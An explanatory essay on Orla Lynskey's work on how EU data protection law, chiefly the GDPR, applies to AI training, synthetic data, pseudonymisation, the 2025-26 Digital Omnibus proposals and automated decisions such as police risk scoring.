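# Orla Lynskey on how the GDPR applies to AI and automated decision-making

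## What the GDPR covers and who must comply

Orla Lynskey is a scholar of European Union data protection law, the rules on how organisations and individuals may use information about other people. She has held the Chair of Law and Technology at University College London since September 2024. Before that, according to the College of Europe's *Orla Lynskey*, she practised law in Brussels from 2007 to 2009 and taught at the London School of Economics from 2012. She is joint Editor-in-Chief of the journal International Data Privacy Law. Her Cambridge doctorate became the book *The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law* (2015), and her article *Complete and effective data protection* (2023) is about how far the law should reach. She mentions generative AI there only in passing, but the article is relevant to AI because developers train models on data about people and organisations use software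 to make decisions about people. In both cases, someone must work out whether the law applies and to whom.

### How the GDPR works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. It covers the processing of personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). Processing is almost anything one can do with such data on a computer, from collecting them to deleting them. Paper records are covered only if they belong to a filing system in which a particular person's file is easy to find. The regulation does not apply to information that is not personal.

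Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a payroll company, works on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

An employer that sorts job applications with software is a controller, and the applications are personal data. Before collecting any CVs, it needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Companies rely heavily on legitimate interests, which allow necessary processing unless the data subject's interests or rights outweigh the controller's.

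The employer must then follow the principles in Article 5 for as long as it has the data. It must process applicants' data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It may not reuse the CVs for a purpose incompatible with recruitment, such as marketing (purpose limitation), or ask for more data than the selection requires (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate and secure, hold them no longer than it needs them, and be able to demonstrate that it complies with these principles. Article 9 also forbids the processing of special category data, such as data on health, religion or political opinion, unless an exception applies.

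Applicants have the right to ask the employer for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to some uses and, in some circumstances, demand deletion. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the employer does not resolve the problem, an applicant can complain to the data protection authority, the independent national regulator, which can order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine.

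The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which underlies the GDPR, contains a separate right to data protection. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that merely processing personal data engages that right. Lynskey therefore describes the whole GDPR as a system of justification, which permits interferences with a fundamental right provided that the controller keeps them proportionate. This helps explain why the Court reads the regulation so broadly. If the rules are what make an interference acceptable, any gap in their coverage leaves the right less protected.

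The Court's stated aim is "effective and complete" protection, but Lynskey argues that these two goals are in tension. Critics had already called data protection "the law of everything". Lynskey adds that it now applies to everyone as well, which is the part she objects to.

### When information counts as personal

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his corrected exam script and was refused on the ground that it contained no personal data. In the *Nowak Judgment* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it did. Information relates to a person, the Court said, if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Any one of these links is enough, and the Court found all three in an exam script. The answers reflect what the candidate knows and sometimes how the candidate thinks, the examiners collect them to judge whether the candidate is fit for the profession,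 and their use decides whether the candidate passes. The examiner's comments in the margin are also personal data about the candidate.

Nowak won under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR keeps the same definition of personal data. Lynskey applies it to academic publishing. A journal sends a manuscript to reviewers without the author's name and calls the process anonymous, but the editor knows who wrote it, so the author is identifiable. The manuscript is therefore personal data, and so are the reviewers' comments, because they evaluate the author's work. This would be true even if the author had used ChatGPT to write the manuscript and it cited sources that do not exist, because the definition also covers false information.

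The Court had taken a narrower view in YS, a 2014 case. It held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data about the applicant, partly because the right of access exists to let people check their data, and nobody can check a legal analysis for accuracy in that way. Lynskey thinks the Court should have decided whether the law applied before considering which rights would be useful. The Court separated these two questions in Nowak, and Lynskey treats YS as an anomaly.

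The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, whose 2018 article *The Law of Everything* gave the debate its slogan, illustrates how broad the definition of personal data can be with the example of Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. A public-private project there gathered data, including rainfall and wind speed, from many sources to predict and prevent trouble. The project used the weather data to assess and influence the behaviour of people on the street, and could combine it with sensor data that might identify them. Under the Nowak test, rainfall data can therefore be personal data. Purtova worries that if demanding duties apply to practically all information, they will become impossible to comply with and people will ignore them.

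The example of the same street does not trouble Lynskey. She argues that the law protects people's rights, and that data matter only as a means of affecting them. A passer-by needs protection precisely when someone uses the weather to judge whether they are likely to commit an offence. She also takes up the scholar Lorenzo Dalla Corte's point that data can be personal at some times and not at others. For example, figures on a car's performance are about the car until an employer or insurer uses them to assess the driver.

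That answers much of Purtova's objection, since a weather archive does not have to treat every rain gauge reading as personal data. But part of the objection remains, because many of the controller's duties apply at collection, when whoever collects the figures may not know what a later user will do with them.

Under the broad test, a score that ranks job applicants relates to each applicant by its purpose and effect, even if nothing that went into the model looked personal. The article does not spell this out, but it follows from its reasoning. Lynskey does say that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, can become personal data when somebody uses them to make a decision about an identified individual. A definition based only on what a record is about would miss both cases.

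### How little makes a controller

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the EU Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly, so very few people fall outside the law because their activities are small or private. Mrs Lindqvist, a church catechist in Sweden, wrote short descriptions of her colleagues for a website as coursework for an evening class. Swedish prosecutors charged her with illegal data processing, and the Court refused her the exemption because anyone on the internet could read the page. It also refused the exemption for a home security camera that filmed the public footpath.

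The definition of controller does even more to expand who must comply. In Google Spain, the 2014 "right to be forgotten" case, the Court held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data on the pages it links to, because this was needed for effective and complete protection. In 2018 it held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page, who had set some parameters for Facebook's visitor statistics, is a joint controller with Facebook. In Fashion ID, decided in 2019, the Court found joint control even though the company had set no such parameters.

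Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. When a visitor opened the page, the button's code sent data from the visitor's device to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked on anything or had a Facebook account. Fashion ID had no influence over what Facebook then did with the data. The Court assessed each stage of the processing separately and held that Fashion ID was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for anything Facebook did afterwards.

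The Court found that Fashion ID had decisive influence because it knew what the button did, no data would have flowed without the button, and both companies benefited. It added that a joint controller does not need access to the data. Lynskey concludes that "very little" influence over the "why" and "how" of data processing is enough to make somebody a controller.

Her example of a student society that runs a Facebook page shows the problem. Facebook places cookies on visitors' devices and compiles statistics about them. Under the Court's rulings, the society is a joint controller for the part of this processing that it makes possible. If a visitor asks the society to provide, correct or delete her data, it cannot do so because it does not hold the data. Article 26 expects joint controllers to agree who does what, but a student society does not negotiate with Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta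 has added a clause to its terms under which it handles such requests. This lets the society comply with the law, but only for as long as Meta keeps the clause.

Even duties that require no data produce odd results. Lynskey borrows an imaginary privacy notice from two other scholars that is honest but useless. In it, a website tells its visitors that it passes their IP addresses to Facebook and doesn't know what Facebook does with them.

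Lynskey sees an advantage in the Court's approach: if website owners are answerable for the tools they embed, they may put pressure on the companies that make them. The privacy group noyb tried this with 101 complaints against sites that used Google Analytics or Facebook's business tools, and regulators told site owners to examine whether they could use such tools lawfully. But site owners have no real say in how the tools work, so the pressure starts with the wrong party. Lynskey prefers the logic of a case in which the Court held that the Jehovah's Witness community was a joint controller of the notes taken by its door-to-door preachers, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The Belgian authority used the same logic against the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body that sets standards for online advertising, and through that one organisation examined almost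 the whole industry.

This is why Lynskey locates the strain in who is covered. The broad definition of personal data protects people whom somebody is judging or influencing, but the broad definition of controller can leave them with a controller that has no means of helping them. It also places individuals, charities, political parties, corner shops and multinationals under the same regulation, whose duties of record-keeping and documented accountability suit an office with staff. General guidance for all of them is hard to write, and misunderstandings spread. In 2019 the Irish regulator had to reassure the General Post Office in Dublin that it could keep public bins outside its building. The broad definition also adds to regulators' workload. Where compliance is impossible, the Court has turned to a vague formula about a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which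 Lynskey also criticises.

Lynskey argues that the law's completeness is in tension with its effectiveness, but she does not claim to have proved that it has made the law ineffective. She suggests that the legislature reconsider whom the law covers and which duties suit which kind of controller. A weakness in this argument is that the breadth of "controller" is tied to the breadth of "personal data". If fewer things were personal data, fewer people would be controllers, so some who accept Lynskey's diagnosis of overload would rather narrow the definition of personal data. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the privacy policy think tank CIPL, takes this position, arguing that too broad a reading of personal data draws limited compliance resources away from the risks that matter to individuals.

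### EDPS v SRB

The Court has since adjusted the definition itself. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Pseudonymised data carry no names, but someone with additional, separately kept information can still trace them to individuals. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, decided in their favour, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision.

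The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set that ruling aside. It went further than Nowak by holding that a personal opinion is so closely tied to the person who holds it that nobody needs to examine its content, purpose or effect before concluding that it relates to that person. But it also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying the people behind the data, those people may not be identifiable for that recipient. The SRB gained little from this, because the duty to inform belongs to the relationship between the data subject and the controller. The test was therefore whether the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the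 General Court.

The dispute arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions. That regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out, so the ruling also applies to private companies.

Lynskey's 2023 article treats "what is covered" and "who is covered" as separate questions. After the SRB judgment, the answer to the first depends partly on the second, since the same file can be personal data for one company but not for another. An AI developer that receives pseudonymised records could argue that it holds no personal data. That is an inference from the ruling, and the developer would still have to show that it could not identify anyone by means it was reasonably likely to use. The organisation that collected the records cannot rely on this argument.

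### The proposal to narrow the definition

The European Commission had supported the SRB in court. On 19 November 2025, about eleven weeks after the judgment, it published the GDPR omnibus proposal, which would have written a relative test into Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* calls the test "holder-relative". Under it, data fall outside the regulation for any holder that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A means is not reasonably likely to be used if, for example, the law prohibits identification or identification would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, according to a recital in the draft, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

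The data protection authorities objected at once, in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wanted a definition that says "what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). They also opposed giving the Commission power to decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

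Lynskey's reasoning implies that the Commission had chosen the wrong test, though this too is an inference, as her article predates the proposal. The test depends on what the holder of the data knows, regardless of the holder's power. A student society that cannot identify visitors to its page might have benefited, unless a court held that Facebook's ability to identify them was enough. A large company working with pseudonymised records on millions of people might also have benefited. Supporters of the narrower test would reply that a company poses less of a threat to people it cannot identify. This is often true, but it is less reassuring where records are passed on and a later holder can identify the people in them.

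The member states dropped the new definition from a draft in February, and a compromise text of 21 May again omitted it, along with two of the Commission's other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). That commentary blames the authorities for interpreting the GDPR into a "law of everything" and doubts that they would read new exemptions any more generously.

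Part of the idea returned in a text of 3 September, which kept the general definition of personal data but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The draft of 2 October still allowed this for certain recipients and added safeguards, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

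Germany meanwhile raised the question that Lynskey thinks has been neglected. It held up a vote in Brussels and proposed a new category of low-risk processors, which would exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR entirely. Ströbele Romero reports that observers considered the plan unrealistic and that even some of Germany's allies did not support it. The plan is much blunter than anything in Lynskey's article, where she asks which duties suit which controllers. A complete exemption would spare the student society the tasks it cannot carry out, but it would also remove duties that a small organisation can meet, such as keeping a membership list secure.

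The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The agreed text keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds rules on pseudonymisation. The European Data Protection Board would advise on how to apply these rules consistently. Rudl (2026) therefore describes the definition in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as unchanged only on the surface.

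None of this is law yet. The proposal is separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act that has been in force since July 2026, and it has moved more slowly. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin final negotiations with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants real deregulation. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 2018 text applies as the Court has interpreted it, including in SRB.

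## Training AI models on personal data

The GDPR as it stands covers a company that copies web pages to train an AI model. The pages contain names, opinions and stories about identifiable people, and the company is the controller of those data. Suppose one page is a forum post in which a woman names her brother and describes his epilepsy. The company has to comply with the GDPR for the brother's data, even though it does not know it has them and he has never heard of the company.

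The editors of International Data Privacy Law, including Lynskey, asked early on whether the law could cope with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Kuner, Svantesson and colleagues (2017) raised the question in *Machine learning with personal data*, when Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were already selling machine learning as a cheap cloud service. Cate, Kuner and colleagues (2018) went through the data protection principles in turn in *Expanding the Artificial Intelligence-Data Protection Debate*. Both pieces are short editorials that Lynskey signed jointly, and she might have written something different alone.

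### Why the principles fit badly

Purpose limitation requires the company to state, when it collects data, what it will use them for. The editors doubted that an AI developer can do this, because the results may surprise even the programmers. They quoted the Norwegian data protection authority: "it is not possible to predict what the algorithm will learn". Data minimisation is then hard to apply too, since nobody can say in advance which data a discovery will require.

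Storage limits conflict with a developer's wish to keep data to improve the model. The editors also thought deletion had a downside for the public, because discrimination is much harder to detect or correct without the underlying data. On transparency, they repeated the legal scholar Paul Ohm's question of how anyone can give notice about "the unpredictable and unexplainable".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later took a more relaxed view of purpose. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer can describe the type of model, its expected functions and whether it is for research, internal use or sale, without predicting everything the model will learn. This makes purpose limitation workable but weakens data minimisation, because almost any text is useful if the stated purpose is a chatbot that can discuss anything.

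Transparency remains difficult for scraped data. A controller that obtains personal data from a source other than the data subject must normally inform that person. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB wants it confined to cases that fully meet its conditions. The company in the example has no address for the brother, so it probably won't inform him.

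Cate and colleagues concluded that the tension was fundamental, and that any attempt to reconcile AI with the existing laws risked substantially weakening data protection, substantially interfering with the benefits of AI, or both. The editors thought the principles might need rethinking, partly because the principles "do too little to protect privacy". They wanted more attention to risk management, accountability, data review boards and speedy redress, but did not explain in their four pages how these would work.

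Lynskey argues in her 2023 article that the main strain on the GDPR comes from the range of people who must comply with it. That argument does not justify relaxing the rules for a large AI developer, which, unlike the student society with a Facebook page, holds the data, chooses the methods and can afford lawyers.

### The legitimate interests test

The company also needs a lawful basis. It cannot ask for consent from millions of people it has no way to contact, and it has no contract with them. In practice this leaves legitimate interests. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how that basis applies to AI models, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB replied in December with a three-step test, and the company must pass every step.

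The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent and developing a system to detect fraud. Few developers will fail this requirement unless they are collecting data for future products they have not yet identified.

The company must next show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would be as effective. If a model that involves no personal data would suffice, the company may not use personal data. It must also justify how much personal data it uses. Selecting sources carefully and filtering out irrelevant personal data before training can help it pass the necessity test, even if the remaining data are not anonymous.

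The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data is used. The model's benefits count in the company's favour, including any to those people, such as better access to healthcare. But the EDPB regards indiscriminate scraping as a potentially serious intrusion because of the volume of data and the number of people affected. It adds that people who feel watched may censor themselves.

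Much depends on what people can reasonably expect. Relevant factors include whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person has any relationship with the company, and whether the person knows the data are online. Someone who reviews restaurants under their own name on an open website is in a weaker position than the brother, who published nothing.

A company that would otherwise fail this step can add safeguards, but they must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. People also have the right to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

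The opinion gives developers a long list of factors but no example of a training set that passes. That was probably unavoidable, since the EDPB was advising the authorities on how to assess individual cases. But the company weighs the factors first, by itself, and for everyone in the data at once. It is unlikely to consider the brother's particular circumstances unless he raises them, and he does not know that he should.

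### When a trained model contains personal data

A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply even if the company deletes the scraped pages after training. The model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training, and contains no file on the brother. But according to the EDPB, information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and researchers have shown that it can sometimes be extracted.

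For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that the public can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only employees can access. Some models cannot qualify, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

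This standard is hard to meet because the likelihood must be insignificant for *any* data subject. A model that has memorised one sentence about the brother could fail even if it reveals nothing about anybody else. Passing tests proves only that the model resists the attacks the company tried. A company whose documents do not support its claim of anonymity may also breach its duty to demonstrate compliance.

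Whether a model contains personal data matters most when it was trained unlawfully. If it does and the same company operates it, the data protection authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, that company should check how the developer obtained the data and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

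Under the last of these rules, a company that trains a model unlawfully but then successfully anonymises it may be able to keep using it, although an authority can still penalise the training. The rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models, but less reason to obtain that data lawfully.

The opinion also predates the SRB judgment, under which pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder and not for another. A company that deploys someone else's model might now argue that it has no reasonable means of extracting personal data from it. This is an inference from the judgment, which was not about AI models.

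### How a prohibition became a right on request

The forum post raises a harder problem because epilepsy is health data, so the company needs an exception to the prohibition in Article 9 as well as a lawful basis. The EDPB did not analyse this in its opinion, but it pointed to a 2023 judgment against Meta. In that case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if no exception applies to even one sensitive item in it.

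One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The Court requires the person to have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The sister's post does not meet that test for her brother's data. Read literally, the law therefore seems to forbid training on a large scrape of the web, which is bound to contain many such posts.

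Search engines had already raised the same difficulty. In Google Spain, the Court held that Google must comply with data protection law "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", but did not explain what this phrase meant. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had warned that treating a search engine as a controller could lead to the absurd conclusion that search engines were incompatible with the law.

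The Court faced that problem in GC and Others in 2019. Four people in France had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to an article that identified one of them as a public relations officer for the Church of Scientology, a detail related to religion. The French court asked whether the prohibition on processing special category data applied to a search engine, given its responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

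Google constantly indexes pages about people's health, religion and politics, and none of the exceptions to the prohibition on processing sensitive data readily fits what it does. Read literally, the prohibition would have forced Google to shut down its search engine or change it fundamentally. The Court at first seemed willing to accept this result. It held that the prohibition applies to every kind of processing by every controller, and that exempting search engines would undermine the extra protection that sensitive data are meant to have.

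The Court then reasoned that a search engine is responsible only because it refers users to pages that others have published. It therefore concluded that the prohibition applies to a search engine only through that referral, when a person asks it to remove a link and it checks the request under the supervision of the authorities. This turned a rule that forbids processing in advance into a right that each person must exercise afterwards, so Google may keep linking to a page until someone asks it to stop.

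The change shifts work onto the people the rule is supposed to protect, who have to find the link, know that they can object, and make a request. Lynskey reports that Google had received 1.4 million requests to remove links by August 2023, but points out that one cannot tell from this figure who makes the requests or whether Google handles them properly.

Lynskey considers the ruling a departure from both the wording and the structure of the law. In her view, the Court maintained the fiction that the GDPR applied fully to Google while adapting a prohibition to fit Google's business model. She worries more about the ruling's effect on other companies. If controllers have lighter duties when their technology cannot comply, engineers have an incentive to build technology that cannot comply. She mentions blockchains, shared ledgers designed so that nobody can alter past entries, and asks, in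 one sentence of a long article, whether a tool like ChatGPT could escape duties on the same ground.

Defenders of the ruling call the formula a safety valve against disproportionate duties. Search engines are extremely useful, and a reading of Article 9 that outlawed them would have been hard to defend. Lynskey accepts that their value might justify some accommodation, but objects that the Court gave no criteria, so nobody can tell who else qualifies. The legal scholar Claudia Quelle has suggested risk as the criterion, but Lynskey replies that this will not help with provisions that do not mention risk. She considers proportionality more rigorous, though she concedes that it is difficult to apply to an outright prohibition.

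How far the ruling could help an AI developer is a matter of inference, and the comparison with a search engine is weak. Google linked to pages that others had published, whereas a developer makes its own copy and chooses which sources to include. Removing what a model has absorbed about one person is also much harder than removing a link, so a right to removal on request might give the brother very little.

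The case for some kind of exception is as strong for AI as it was for search engines. No developer can read billions of pages to find every mention of an illness, and automatic filters will miss some, so web-scale training can be lawful only if there is an exception. Lynskey's argument suggests that the legislature should write this exception openly, with conditions, instead of leaving it to the courts.

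### The proposed rules for AI training

The European Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would add an Article 88c stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people affected outweigh the company's, particularly where those people are children. Companies would have to minimise data when selecting sources and training the model, guard against disclosing data that remain in the model, and be more open with the public. People would have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data.

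This new lawful basis would change less in substance than the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests by listing it among the proposal's standout points. The EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a basis for AI training, and companies would still have to weigh the interests on both sides. The unconditional right to object would improve on the present rule, under which people must give reasons and the company can sometimes override them. However, it would help only people who know that a company has their data.

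The change to Article 9 is more important. The Commission would add an exception for processing special category data when developing and operating AI. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, and would have to remove any it found anyway. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

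By Lynskey's reasoning, this approach improves on the responsibilities formula in one way, because it gives the developer written duties that apply before anyone complains. But the reference to disproportionate effort brings back the incentive she warned about, since a developer whose model makes removal difficult qualifies for the easier duty sooner. The legislature could reduce this problem by requiring that effort be judged against what the developer could have done before training, though Lynskey has not proposed this.

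Lawyers at Pinsent Masons broadly welcomed the Commission's wider digital package as a "sea change" in EU regulation. Developers stand to gain most from the Article 9 exception, because the Meta judgment leaves them at serious legal risk without it. Opponents dispute that the proposal is a simplification. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that it alters lawful bases and the safeguards for sensitive data, and that several of its changes would lower protection. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said in their joint opinion of February 2026, quoted by SW Group, that the changes "go far beyond a targeted or technical amendment of the GDPR". These criticisms address the whole proposal, but they apply more strongly to the new exception for sensitive data than to Article 88c, which largely confirms current practice.

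### Whether synthetic data solve the problem

In *Synthetic Data*, Gal and Lynskey (2023) examined whether developers could avoid these problems by training on artificial data. Lynskey wrote the article, which the Iowa Law Review published in 2024, with Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa. They cited a prediction that 60% of the data used to train AI would be synthetic by 2024, and argued that such data upset the balance existing laws strike between the usefulness of data and values such as privacy.

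They distinguish between methods that transform collected data, methods that reduce the need for it, and methods that do not use it directly. For example, a hospital might slightly alter patients' ages and test results while preserving the overall pattern. A carmaker with too few photographs of stop signs might generate more from the ones it has. A program can produce games of Go from the rules alone.

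Only the last method avoids collected data, and it works best when the rules are known. The main point of Strandburg, Cofone and Tilmes (2025) in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, a largely sympathetic reply, is that synthetic data are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The rules of Go are certain, but an employer that invents the CVs of successful applicants has to guess what makes an applicant successful. The hospital's legal problem arises earlier, when it processes health data to create the artificial records. It needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception for that step.

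Synthetic records can also reveal real people. Someone with a rare combination of characteristics may still be recognisable after the transformation, and members of small minorities are particularly at risk. Adding random noise makes identification harder but tends to reduce accuracy most for these groups. If the transformation does prevent identification, the data may fall outside privacy law, so people who gain technical protection may lose legal protection. Gal and Lynskey recognise this drawback, according to the reply.

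Strandburg and colleagues think the focus on identification is too narrow. If a company makes synthetic data from information about its users' sexual orientation, the patterns remain, and the company can use them to draw conclusions about people who were never in the original data. Strandburg and colleagues want the law to set standards according to risk instead of whether data are personal or anonymous. Gal and Lynskey share the concern about harmful inferences but warn that rules that are too broad could make publicly available data much less useful.

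Lynskey's view that synthetic data can become personal through their use offers a partial answer. If an insurer used a model trained on artificial patients to assess the brother, the GDPR would apply to that assessment, but that would not give him a say in how the developer built the model.

Gal and Lynskey point out that better data can also do harm, since more accurate profiles could help companies charge each customer the most they will pay, or help campaigns manipulate voters. They argue that the law should encourage accuracy where it increases welfare and prohibit it where it significantly reduces welfare. The GDPR's accuracy principle does not address these harms, because the profiles would be correct.

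Amazon once built a tool to rank job applicants and trained it on CVs from earlier years, most of them from men. It learned to mark down CVs that showed the applicant was a woman. Training the tool on invented CVs might have corrected the imbalance, or made it worse if Amazon had guessed wrongly about what a successful woman's CV looks like. Strandburg and colleagues observe that Amazon would still have had to run the tool on real applicants' CVs.

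## Rights against automated decisions

An applicant rejected by a tool like Amazon's can invoke Article 22 GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The 1995 directive already contained a similar right. Lynskey doubts that this kind of right protects people reliably, and her most detailed argument concerns the police, who work under a parallel rule.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually doesn't change the applicant's legal rights, but it can matter just as much to them. The GDPR does not define "decision", though a recital (part of its explanatory preamble) gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online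 recruitment without any human intervention.

If an employer's software scores applicants and emails a rejection to everyone below 60, Article 22 applies. If a recruiter reads the CVs and sometimes overrules the score, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. A recruiter who approves the software's list without looking at it has no meaningful involvement, so the decision is still solely automated.

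There are three exceptions. The employer may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer with twelve applicants would struggle to show that automating the decision was necessary.

An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for special category data, which the software may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases. The employer must also tell applicants that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the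 logic involved".

For years it was unclear whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right that people had to invoke. If it was only a right, a company could automate decisions and adjust only when somebody objected. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, recommended treating Article 22 as a prohibition, but its guidance did not bind the courts.

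### The separate rule for the police

When police forces investigate or prevent crime, they fall under the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. The EU adopted the two together, and each member state has to write the directive into national law. A private company that analyses data for the police stays under the GDPR unless national law gives it public powers. Neither the GDPR nor the directive covers national security.

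Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards. In *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019), Lynskey finds this rule stricter in some respects than Article 22 of the GDPR. It is plainly a prohibition, and it forbids outright any profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The police also cannot rely on a suspect's consent, which would mean little given the imbalance of power.

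In other respects the directive is weaker. The only safeguard it specifies is human intervention, so a member state may not have to let people put their case or contest the outcome. It also does not explicitly require the police to tell people about any automated decision-making. Member states can offer more protection than the directive requires, so a suspect's position depends heavily on national law.

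### How a police risk score fares

Lynskey tests the rule on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in north-east England developed with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. HART estimated how likely an offender was to reoffend, and those it classed as moderate-risk could join a rehabilitation programme. Its designers built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Of its 34 predictors, 29 concerned the person's offending history. The others were age, gender, two forms of postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about them.

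HART's accuracy was 62.8% in one assessment, down from an initial estimate of 68.5%. Its designers preferred overestimating risk to underestimating it. If officers had simply followed the tool, they would have treated too many low-risk and medium-risk people as high-risk, and some of those people could have lost a place on the programme.

A suspect must first show that the police processed personal data. This is easy to show for the 34 predictors, which describe an identified person, and for the resulting score, whose purpose and effect are to influence that person's future. Lynskey was less sure about the stage in between, when the model combines the predictors. In 2019 she thought the narrow YS ruling on personal data might still hold after Nowak, but by 2023 she treated it as an anomaly.

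Software that predicts where crimes will happen is harder to classify as processing personal data. PredPol, which Kent Police used, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor makes another nearby more likely. It used only the type, location and time of past crimes to mark areas where more were likely. Lynskey argues that these data probably relate to the people in those areas, because the police use them to decide how to treat people there. The police could also combine them with camera footage or phone records to identify individuals. Because it isn't certain that the data relate to them, residents of a marked area would have to establish this before they had any data protection rights.

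The custody officer's role also makes it harder for a suspect to rely on Article 11. The designers of HART meant it to advise officers, who made the final decision. If an officer really exercises judgement, the decision is not solely automated and Article 11 does not apply. If officers leave a risky decision to the algorithm, consciously or not, Lynskey thinks the law should treat that decision as automated. A suspect can't easily see which of these happens inside the police station.

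On the question of effects, the police can again rely on the officer's role, arguing that HART's score harms nobody because only the officer's decision affects the suspect. It is unclear whether the stigma of living in an area marked by PredPol counts as a sufficient effect, or whether each resident must show individual harm.

A suspect who overcomes these obstacles may still lose because of the exception. A member state can authorise the practice by law, provided that the law includes safeguards and respects the EU Charter. Lynskey says governments can "dodge" the prohibition this way.

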